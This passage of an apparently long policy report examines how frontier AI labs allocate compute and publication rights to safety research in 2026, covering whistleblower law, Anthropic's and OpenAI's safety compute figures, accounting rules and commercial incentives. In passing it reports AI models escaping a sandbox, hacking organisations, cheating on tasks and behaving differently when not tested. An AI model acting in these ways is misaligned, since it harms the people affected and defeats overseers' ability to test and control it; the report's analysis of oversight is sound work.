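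| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet law | Current and former employees and independent contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, AI-related breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and responsible people inside the company |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive, together since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer's channel, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited cases |

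SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies may not punish covered employees for protected reports or use contracts to prevent those reports. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

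An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that a protected report contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. If the October dismissals went to court under SB 53, OpenAI would have to explain in detail what it has so far described only as a breach of trust. Korbak, for example, would first have to show that his warnings about monitoring concerned either a violation of SB 53 or a danger serious enough to be covered by it.

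Retaliation is very difficult to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and an outsider has no way to tell which account is true.

SB 53 does not list METR, Redwood or journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures. An employee who gave METR confidential evidence of a catastrophic risk without permission could therefore lose the protection they would have had if they had sent it to the attorney general. Outside evaluators may be better able than the attorney general to understand such evidence, but the law does not generally protect employees who speak to them.

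The federal bill would protect more people and cover a wider range of dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress could also weaken California's rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports on a separate House package that would replace state frontier safety laws with federal ones. Whether SB 53's employee protections survive would depend on the package's final wording.

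Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office has run a secure channel for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. The Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation has covered these reports since August 2026. Someone in San Francisco can use the channel but would struggle to challenge a dismissal in California under European employment law. Most of DeepMind's London staff are in a similar position because Britain has left the EU.

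EU law allows public disclosure mainly when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time, when the public is in imminent danger, or when reporting to the authorities would be futile or risky. In these cases, a worker can go to a newspaper. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to newspapers.

### The law applied to three complaints

If a researcher asks for 200 GPUs to test whether a model behaves worse when it does not detect that it is being tested, and an executive refuses, the dispute is about priorities. Under all three sets of rules, the company would usually decide. The researcher may complain to a manager, but SB 53 does not protect the complaint just because it mentions safety.

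The answer could change if the company had promised to run that test. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If the framework commits the company to testing every new model for this behaviour, and the company releases one untested because nobody would approve the chips, the researcher can report a possible breach of the law. In the EU, a report could concern the AI Act's duty to evaluate the most capable models. In either case, the researcher should report the missing test rather than the refusal of compute, which only explains why the test is missing.

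A false public pledge about compute is harder to classify. Suppose a company announces in 2026 that it spends 20% of its compute on preventing catastrophic risks, and a safety researcher has seen logs in which the figure is 2%. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages such risks, so a report to the attorney general could be protected. The researcher needs only reasonable cause to believe that the statement breaks the law.

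OpenAI's actual pledge would be a weaker case. The company made it in 2023, before SB 53 existed, and left open how it would calculate the 20%. SB 53 also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An employee would have a better case if, since January 2026, OpenAI had made a specific claim that its records contradicted. A pledge to fund economic research would probably fall outside this part of SB 53, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover layoffs.

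Other laws might apply to a false pledge. An older California statute protects employees of any company who report suspected breaches of state or federal law to the government or a superior. If the company used the pledge to attract investors, the researcher could also report possible fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules forbid agreements that stop people from contacting it. The federal bill could protect the researcher if the false pledge broke a federal law related to AI. EU protection would depend on whether the false pledge breached the AI Act, for instance because the company repeated it when the AI Office requested information.

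The law is most useful to a researcher who finds a serious danger when the company withholds the result. For example, a team might discover that a model already on sale can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and executives might neither fix it nor let the team publish. A covered employee in California could take the finding to the attorney general or a federal authority, even if their employment contract required confidentiality. The federal bill would let a contractor who worked on the tests do the same. In Europe, the researcher could go to the AI Office if the company had breached its duty to reduce the risk, and perhaps to the press if the danger was imminent.

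None of these laws would require the company to publish the paper. In California, the attorney general might act on the finding without other scientists or the model's users ever seeing it. SB 53 also covers fewer dangers than safety researchers study. A finding that a chatbot makes some users' delusions worse might not meet the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, even if the chatbot harmed more people than that over a year. The federal bill might cover it as a specific danger to public health, but until Congress passes the bill, a researcher in California would have to show that withholding the result broke some other law.

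## The figures companies published for safety compute in 2026

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the compute for AI-led research. The senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024 about its 20% pledge had asked for this kind of figure. OpenAI has given a figure for compute that it moved towards safety. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it was moving staff to safety projects and delaying its next model.

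### Anthropic's sample week

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the company's compute, the share of its research that AI performs, and how well it oversees its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic wrote that the public needed more information as the world considered slowing AI development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a slowdown five days earlier.

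Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, a total that excludes the compute that ran Claude for customers. The estimate is based on a snapshot of how Anthropic used all its capacity from 13 to 20 July, according to the Israeli press report *אנתרופיק מציגה* ("Anthropic presents") in Globes. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of safety work.

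The 12% figure covers only the part of Anthropic's research that Claude now leads. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* both reported that about 12% of the compute used by this AI-led research went to safety.

The two percentages imply that AI-led research used no more than about half of all research compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. The rest of Anthropic's research must also have had a safety share below 6%. For example, if AI-led research used a quarter of the compute, about 4% of the remaining compute went to safety.

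Safety's share may be higher in AI-led research because testing a model thousands of times is easy to hand over to an AI. Large training runs, which use far more compute and count as capability work, may still be led by people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed ways to track whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. Anthropic's 12% is mildly encouraging on that question, but it measures chip use rather than research progress.

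Some press accounts misstated the 12% figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute, confusing the safety share of AI-led research with the size of AI-led research. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". This suggests that the percentages refer to all of the company's compute, and it describes safety research as monitoring, which Anthropic measured separately.

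The 26% in several headlines is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. To calculate it, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work"). The 26% measures work and the 12% measures compute, so multiplying them would not give the amount of safety compute in AI-led research.

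A single week may not be typical, because a large training run can take up much of a company's research compute while it lasts. Suppose safety experiments use 6 of every 100 research chips and a training run uses 40. If the run ends and those 40 chips go to serving customers, the safety share of research compute rises from 6% to 10%, although the safety teams are using the same number of chips as before.

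July may also not represent the rest of the year. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate on slowing down. It plans to publish them regularly, so later samples could show whether the July week was unusual.

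### Mixed-purpose work

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic described its figures as conservative because when compute served safety and capability equally, it counted that compute toward capability. For example, a model trained to grade other models' work could improve safety by catching models that cheat on their tasks, and could also help train models to do those tasks better.

The effect of this rule depends on how much mixed-purpose work a company does. A hypothetical company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for research and 60 for everything else, mostly serving customers. Safety research takes 2.4 units, which is 6% of research compute and 2.4% of the total. Another 4 units of research serve safety and capability equally. The last two rows of the table assume that 0.8 of the 2.4 safety units also improve capability a little, and that the company uses 5 of its non-research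 units to monitor its products for misuse.

| What the company counts as safety | Units | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that mainly serves safety | 2.4 | 6% | 2.4% |
| The same, plus half of the mixed-purpose work | 4.4 | 11% | 4.4% |
| The same, plus all of the mixed-purpose work | 6.4 | 16% | 6.4% |
| Only safety research with no benefit for capability | 1.6 | 4% | 1.6% |
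| Research that mainly serves safety, plus product monitoring | 7.4 | – | 7.4% |

The company runs the same jobs in every row. A spokesperson who wanted a large number could choose 16%, a critic could choose 1.6%, and both figures would be correctly calculated.

Anthropic's rule is more conservative than counting all mixed-purpose work as safety, but Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a stricter one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would count any compute that improves capability as capability compute, even if it also helps safety. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a precise definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases.

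Their strictness suits their purpose, which is to let outsiders check whether a company has slowed down. A company that had promised to cut capability research would be tempted to relabel it as safety research, and the strict rule makes that harder. But the rule would also understate the support that safety researchers receive. If a company gave a safety team every chip it asked for, and the team's method turned out to make models slightly more capable, none of the project's compute would count toward the safety total.

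Dean and Larsen also give an example of what a company might disclose, in which serving customers takes 19% of all compute and customer use that feeds back into training takes another 2%. Capability research takes 64%, research without significant capability effects 4%, software that checks for misuse 4%, and idle chips 7%. The 4% for non-capability research is about 6% of research compute, close to Anthropic's figure. Counting the misuse checks as safety would double safety's share of all compute to 8%.

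If a company leaves idle chips out of the total, every other share goes up slightly. The Indian Express, Mint, Globes and Infobae reported Anthropic's estimate without mentioning how the company treated idle chips or classified particular jobs.

### Compute as a measure of effort

Five days before Anthropic published the 6% figure, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. This referred to efforts in general, including advocacy for regulation and informing the public, which need staff but little compute, so it can be consistent with the 6% figure, which few readers would call substantial.

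According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety research's share of compute cannot represent the company's whole safety effort.

The team in the earlier example, which studies how models behave under testing, asked for 48,000 GPU-hours. A hundred experiments of that size would use 4.8 million GPU-hours, while a training run on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days would use 216 million. If a company approved all hundred requests and ran nothing else besides the training run, safety would have about 2% of its compute.

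The argument is weaker for safety research that needs large models, such as the automated researcher that OpenAI's Superalignment team planned. Also, a team that has learned that executives refuse large requests will propose small experiments, and its modest use of compute will then seem to confirm that safety research needs little compute.

A fixed share of spending is harder to interpret when the total is growing. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. If Anthropic spent 2.4% of its total on safety research, like the hypothetical company, that would have been about $240 million in the quarter.

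At that rate of growth, a safety team with a constant 6% of research compute could spend four times as much after a year, provided research's share of the total stayed the same. Even if safety's share fell to 3%, its budget would double. But the price of compute has also risen. If the company had to pay the 60% more per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis estimated, the team would get 2.5 times as much compute with a 6% share, or 25% more with a 3% share.

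The amount of work may also have grown. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A team that has to test more models, each more expensive to run than the last, could fall behind even if its budget grew.

### OpenAI's shift of 5 to 10%

According to a second-hand account of an MIT Technology Review article, OpenAI's Mark Chen said the company had moved 5 to 10% of its compute from training new models to safety. In August, TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. This may be the same decision Chen described.

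The wording doesn't specify which compute total the percentage applies to. In the hypothetical company, 5 to 10% of all compute would be 5 to 10 units, at least twice what safety research had before. If Chen meant research compute, the shift would be 2 to 4 units. If he meant only the compute used to train new models, and that came to 20 units, the shift would be 1 to 2 units.

Chen's figure is also an increase with no stated starting point. An extra 5 units could raise safety compute from 1 unit to 6, or from 15 to 20. His earlier statement in The Irish Times was about foundational research in general and does not give the starting point for safety.

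Compute moved "towards safety" does not necessarily go to researchers. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring would need about 20% extra compute, as Constantin reported. If that 20% applied to work using 30 of every 100 units of compute, monitoring would take 6 units, within the 5 to 10% of all compute that Chen described. OpenAI could therefore have moved that amount without approving any additional safety experiments. Whether it did so is unknown.

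How long safety teams keep the chips also matters, because a company can lend chips while a training run is on hold and take them back when the run resumes. A few weeks would be enough for many tests of an existing model, but not for a project that has to retrain a large model, study the result and retrain it again.

For these reasons, Chen's figure cannot be compared with Anthropic's 6%, and it does not show whether OpenAI is keeping its 2023 pledge. Comparing either company with Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would require figures that cover the same period, use the same kind of total and follow the same rule for mixed-purpose work. Companies mostly decide for themselves what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that the public depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" for data on how far AI has automated AI research.

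Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor metrics like the ones it published, although Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given such evaluators the full access they promised.

### Anthropic's delay and staff moves

According to Constantin, Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, when OpenAI did. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the decision.

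He also announced staffing changes, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams for pre-training, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) and inference (running finished models). It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders.

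These moves are better evidence of a change in priorities than new hiring would be, because the teams that build and run the models lose experienced people. But the number covers several kinds of work, including security engineering. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and begun to replace outside software with its own. This work may reduce the risk of harm, but it does not help a researcher find out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

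More staff may also mean less compute for each researcher. Suppose 80 safety researchers share 2.4 units of compute, or 0.03 units each, and 100 people join them. If the allocation stays at 2.4 units, each person's share falls by more than half. Keeping each share at 0.03 units would take 5.4 units in total. The shortage would be smaller if many of the newcomers worked on security and needed few chips.

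The delay could free the chips that the training run would have used. Anthropic could give them to safety researchers, but it could also use them to serve customers or to run other capability experiments.

Anthropic's safety percentage may not include the new work either. Mathur reports that the company is improving its pre-training data and its reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks models train on) to make its models better aligned. Someone who moved from a capability team to that project would count as safety staff, but the compute for training a model on the improved tasks might still count as capability compute, since the same training makes the model more capable.

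Extra time may help some researchers as much as extra chips. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained AI to help research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The hypothetical team that asked for 200 GPUs for ten days could finish its tests within those 14 days. With only 100 GPUs, it would need twenty days, and Anthropic could start using the model for research before the results came in.

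### Compute used and compute requested

Anthropic's 6% measures the compute that safety work used. To tell whether the company met its researchers' requests, an outsider would also need to know how much they asked for. Suppose two companies each give safety research 2.4 units of compute out of 40, so both report 6%. Safety teams at one asked for 2.5 units and received nearly everything, while those at the other asked for 10 and had to drop most of their experiments.

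Safety researchers could also be short of compute at a company that devotes a higher percentage to safety. If the second company raised its safety compute to 5 units, its share would rise to 12.5%, more than twice the first company's, but its researchers would still have only half of what they asked for.

An average can also hide differences between teams. If evaluations took 2 of the 2.4 units because the company has to test each model before release, alignment and interpretability researchers would share the remaining 0.4. They could complain of a shortage even though the company's 6% figure was correct.

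A series of figures would be more useful than a single one. If Anthropic's safety share fell from 6% to 2% over a year in which its research compute stayed the same, researchers' complaints of new refusals would be easier to believe. If the share rose and the complaints continued, the next question would be which teams had received the extra compute.

Sometimes one safety project loses resources to another. In a log of changes to its safety goals, Anthropic recorded on 5 May 2026 that it had postponed the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted to concentrate resources on another goal, "Leveling up across the board", which it expected to bring greater safety benefits. Anthropic did not specify in the entry whether those resources were staff, money or chips. If they were chips, a researcher on the postponed projects could truthfully have said that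 Anthropic had turned down a request for compute, even though the decision would not have changed the percentage of compute going to safety.

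## Whether commercial priorities explain the obstacles

Outsiders can sometimes establish that a company refused a request or rewrote a paper but still not know why it did so. Many of the researchers blame commercial pressure. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and former DeepMind scientists thought their employer was protecting Gemini. But a company could also refuse compute or block a paper for other reasons, and some of these explain particular cases better.

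### The commercial explanation

The commercial explanation starts with the shortage of chips, since giving some to one team usually means refusing another. A company earns money by selling access to its models and by releasing better ones. Safety research seldom brings in traceable revenue, so executives tend to favor other teams' requests. A safety paper can even reduce sales by exposing a flaw in a product, or help a rival by explaining how the product works.

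Over a year, a company can leave its safety team with very few resources even if no executive opposes safety and each decision to favour a product is reasonable.

Anthropic described some of these incentives in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public. Reuters saw a draft in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic wrote that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. It also wrote that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety research.

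Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had good reason both to be frank about where its revenue comes from and to list every conceivable risk. The passage on competition for compute therefore confirms the incentive but does not show that Anthropic has turned down any particular safety project.

The public version of Anthropic's IPO filing, submitted on 26 October, shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and spending of $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, economist Li Gan (2026) calculates from the same filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending. If that percentage applies to the $8.95 billion, serving them cost at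 most $2.4 billion, and Anthropic had at least $6.70 of revenue for each dollar it spent on that compute.

A safety experiment that uses $100,000 of compute could therefore displace $670,000 of sales, if customers are waiting for the capacity and would pay the average price. Anthropic says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. But the other 73% of its compute spending, at least $6.5 billion, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Anthropic was already giving up many sales to do research, so a safety team there competes for compute mainly with work on the next model, which the company expects to bring in revenue later.

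Publishing unwelcome findings could also lose a company major customers. *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. Anthropic's revenue that year was about $4.6 billion, so the two customers paid around $1.1 billion between them. If a paper led one of them to switch to a rival, the lost revenue could far exceed the cost of the research.

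Anthropic's legal form offers safety research some protection. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors could not outvote them to cut safety spending. The prospectus mentions the "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but that purpose doesn't determine how much the company spends on safety.

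The founders also face competition. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, interprets the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

### Rival explanations

Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern of refusals.

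| Explanation | What outsiders should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Commercial priorities | Work that does not help the main products loses most often, and papers change when they could hurt sales, even if they contain no secrets or errors |
| Scarcity that hits every team | Product and capability teams face similar refusals, which ease when new chips arrive |
| Protection of trade secrets | Reviewers remove designs and methods but leave criticism and test results |
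| Security | Reviewers remove dangerous details, and papers on flaws appear once the developer has had time to fix them |
| Internal politics | A team's support rises and falls with that of its allies in management |
| Disagreement about a project's worth | Executives give scientific reasons at the time, and other safety projects get the resources |

These explanations can overlap. Scarcity makes executives choose between teams, for example, and commercial priorities may then decide which team loses.

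### Refused compute

Teams across OpenAI and Google were short of chips. OpenAI's Sora and image-generation teams also complained about a lack of compute, and Google cut compute even for Shazeer's team. So even a company that valued safety as highly as its products would have refused some safety researchers' requests for compute.

Scarcity alone is a weaker explanation for Superalignment's shortage, because OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the compute it had already secured. It could have kept the promise by taking compute from other teams or from customers, without buying more chips, but its executives evidently chose not to take enough to bring the team anywhere near that share.

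The people who spoke to the Financial Times said that researchers outside OpenAI's main work on language models were short of resources. Commercial priorities would produce this pattern, since ChatGPT runs on those models. But Tworek's capability project and Sora also lost out, so neither capability research nor products were guaranteed support.

Internal politics may have worsened Superalignment's shortage after the board crisis but probably didn't cause it, because Kahn's sources agreed that the team had never come close to 20%.

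Disagreement about the work's value is harder to rule out. Pachocki had a scientific reason for doubting Tworek's approach, but OpenAI's reasons for refusing Superalignment are not public. If executives simply thought the team's ideas were weak, they could have funded other research on the same problem, but OpenAI has named no such projects that outsiders could check.

Scientific and commercial judgement are also hard to separate. An executive may favour the current design of language models because it seems the most promising, but it is also the design the company sells. Anthropic contends that it has to make AI more powerful to make it safer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. Anyone who believes this could give most of the compute to capability research even if that research earned nothing.

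The most likely explanation for the obstacles Superalignment faced is that resources were scarce, so executives had to choose and favoured OpenAI's main models. No published budget or message shows them citing revenue as the reason.

### Altered and blocked papers

The evidence for commercial motives is stronger in the cases about papers, especially at Google in 2020, because Reuters saw internal correspondence. Neither trade secrets nor security can explain why a manager asked for a positive tone, or why a published paper described benefits where the draft had described risks. These changes made products such as YouTube look better and kept no dangerous detail from attackers.

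Google was worried about regulators and lawsuits as well as sales. Regulatory action and lawsuits can both cost a company money, but a university might also soften a paper to avoid a lawsuit. The removal of the legal passage from the paper on training data is therefore weaker evidence of commercial priorities than the request for a positive tone.

The evidence from the Stochastic Parrots dispute is more mixed. Dean's scientific objection is consistent with honest disagreement, but concern for Google's reputation better explains an order to withdraw the paper instead of revising it. Gebru's departure is weaker evidence about Google's motives, because by then she and her managers were also arguing about her conditions for staying.

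Protecting trade secrets is a good explanation for DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers, since the delay lets Google use a new training method before competitors can read about it. Trade secrets don't explain why DeepMind blocked a comparison of Gemini with GPT-4, because test scores reveal little about how to build a model. The obvious explanation is that the results made Gemini look worse. Security concerns could explain delaying the paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities, but not permanently refusing to publish it.

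Protecting trade secrets is a commercial priority because it protects revenue. But a company can keep its methods private and still publish its products' faults. Hiding those faults is a much greater safety concern than hiding the methods.

If OpenAI did discourage its economists from publishing bad news, it would have been concerned with regulation and public opinion at least as much as with immediate sales. Outsiders can't test that explanation without a named paper. Concern for trade secrets and security explains the October 2026 dismissals at least as well as a wish to silence critics does.

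### How ethics staff described their work

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers at technology companies by Ali and colleagues, describes how priorities like these affect daily work. It found that policies, practices and outcomes were "decoupled". A company could adopt ethical principles without consistently applying them to its products.

These workers had little formal authority, and their companies put products and performance metrics first. To change anything, they had to rely on personal influence and persuade one part of the company after another, which is why Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs". Raising a problem could put their position at risk, and the risk was often greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

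A team that depends on one person's influence is vulnerable when that person leaves, as Kahn's sources said Superalignment was when Sutskever left. Carlini's account of forcing his papers through DeepMind's review also suggests that approval depended on the researcher as well as the research.

The study makes the commercial explanation more plausible by showing how safety can lose priority without anyone explicitly deciding against it. It does not measure how often this happens, and staff accounts cannot show how executives weighed a particular request. It also appeared two months before OpenAI's pledge and covered ethics work, much of which needs less compute than alignment experiments.

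### Gan's model of dividing compute

A company that wants to give safety research more compute can take it from customers or from capability research. Gan built a mathematical model to compare the two. In the model, a regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long development may be delayed, then chooses the division of compute that makes a catastrophe least likely.

Gan assumes that capability research starts with 50% of the compute, safety research with 5% and customers with 45%. In this scenario, total compute doubles every six months, and AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing top human experts, with a 75% chance that people lose control of it on the way. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

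All three uses of compute have diminishing returns. Halving capability research's share slows it to about 71% of its previous pace (1/√2). Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of that learning needs no dedicated compute. The value of the service to customers rises with the square root of their compute, so cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% reduces that value by about 11.5% (1 − √(35.2/45)).

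That cut would raise safety's share to 14.8% and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Concentrating the extra safety compute early in the 18 months would reduce the chance to about 51% with the same loss of service, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

Gan's central result compares what is lost by taking chips from customers with what is lost by taking them from capability research. Taking them from customers reduces their service now but delays no new model. Taking them from capability research delays better models, as well as the day when that research is finished and its chips become available to customers.

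If customers could use all of those chips, the delay would lose so much service that taking compute from customers would reduce risk more per unit of service lost (0.084 in the model's units, against 0.062 for taking it from capability research). If customers could use none of them, taking compute from capability research would reduce risk more per unit (0.111 against 0.084). In the starting case, the two sources are equal on this measure if customers can use 63.5% of all compute once development ends.

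The result also depends on capability research's starting share of compute. If that share is above about 64%, capability research is the cheaper source of extra safety compute, however much compute customers could use later. Gan compares this threshold with a figure of 73% for Anthropic and concludes that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research itself, so capability research may have less than 64%.

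The model can't show why a real company refused a request, because the company in Gan's model has no aims of its own, such as making a profit or staying ahead of a rival. It only carries out the regulator's plan. The model also assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute, and leaves out how competitors would respond. The probabilities of catastrophe follow from the assumed risks and are not estimates for Anthropic or any other company.

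An honest disagreement about how much safety research achieves could affect how a company divides its compute. If safety research were only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute for it from customers would sacrifice less than taking it from capability research, even if customers could use none of the chips freed later. Two executives who cared equally about customers and safety could therefore disagree about whether to slow capability research.

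### Commercial reasons to fund safety

Safety research can also help a company make money. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In the draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that the market would reward reliable and safe systems, Dagens PS reports. A bank that lets an AI agent move money would pay more for one that reliably follows instructions. Anthropic also warned that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that risk gives it another financial reason to prevent the harm.

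Anthropic has accepted some commercial costs for safety. Gan cites its statement that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safeguards could keep up. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. These decisions, like its staff moves in November, are evidence that the company does not always put immediate revenue first, although they may protect revenue in the long run.

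Companies have a commercial reason to favour some kinds of safety research over others. Customers notice when a model deletes their files, so research that prevents this can pay for itself. Customers gain little this year from research on supervising AI far more intelligent than people, which was Superalignment's subject. A company can also profit from fixing a flaw without letting anyone publish research on it.

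Commercial priorities should therefore do the most harm to long-term alignment research and to papers that criticise products. Many of the complaints from OpenAI and Google come from these areas. But outsiders know only about complaints that became public, and teams whose work visibly helps a product may have had less to complain about.

### Researchers' bargaining power

Leading researchers have some power to resist commercial pressure, because companies compete fiercely to employ them. Curi reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers. The need to retain staff therefore gives companies another commercial reason to fund safety research.

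Employees have influenced some company decisions. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other staff told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California.

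It is uncertain how much credit the researchers deserve. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's policy positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the AI companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents.

None of these examples involves researchers winning compute or permission to publish, which may be harder to obtain. Brockman could cancel a donation without taking anything from another team, but chips for a safety project have to come from someone else, perhaps researchers who are just as hard to replace. Shazeer's experience at Google suggests that even a very expensive researcher can lose when competing for chips.

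### The 2026 resignations

Several researchers who resigned in 2026 warned publicly about AI, but their warnings were general rather than complaints about compute or publication. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, came closest to such a complaint when he left in February. He wrote that the team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Scripps News reports that he also found it hard to ensure that the organisation's principles guided its actions.

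Sharma's account resembles the gap between policy and practice that Ali and colleagues described. But in the passages these outlets report, he mentions no refused request or blocked paper, and he does not say where the pressure came from. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same week, objected to advertising in ChatGPT because she feared it would give the company a reason to manipulate users. Scripps News reports no complaint from her about compute or publication.

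Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at Anthropic and not on a safety team, resigned in September over recursive self-improvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. His account supports the view that competition shapes their priorities, but he did not describe either company refusing compute to a safety team.

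DNA India reports that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left DeepMind's AGI safety work and warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Chughtai called for companies to slow down and be more transparent, which is not the same as saying that DeepMind had blocked his papers. Engels said he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind. He turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR because of the dangers he saw in superintelligent AI.

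David Robinson has worked on safety, but his scathing article about OpenAI in The Atlantic would count as a complaint of this kind only if it described researchers being refused compute or having their research obstructed.

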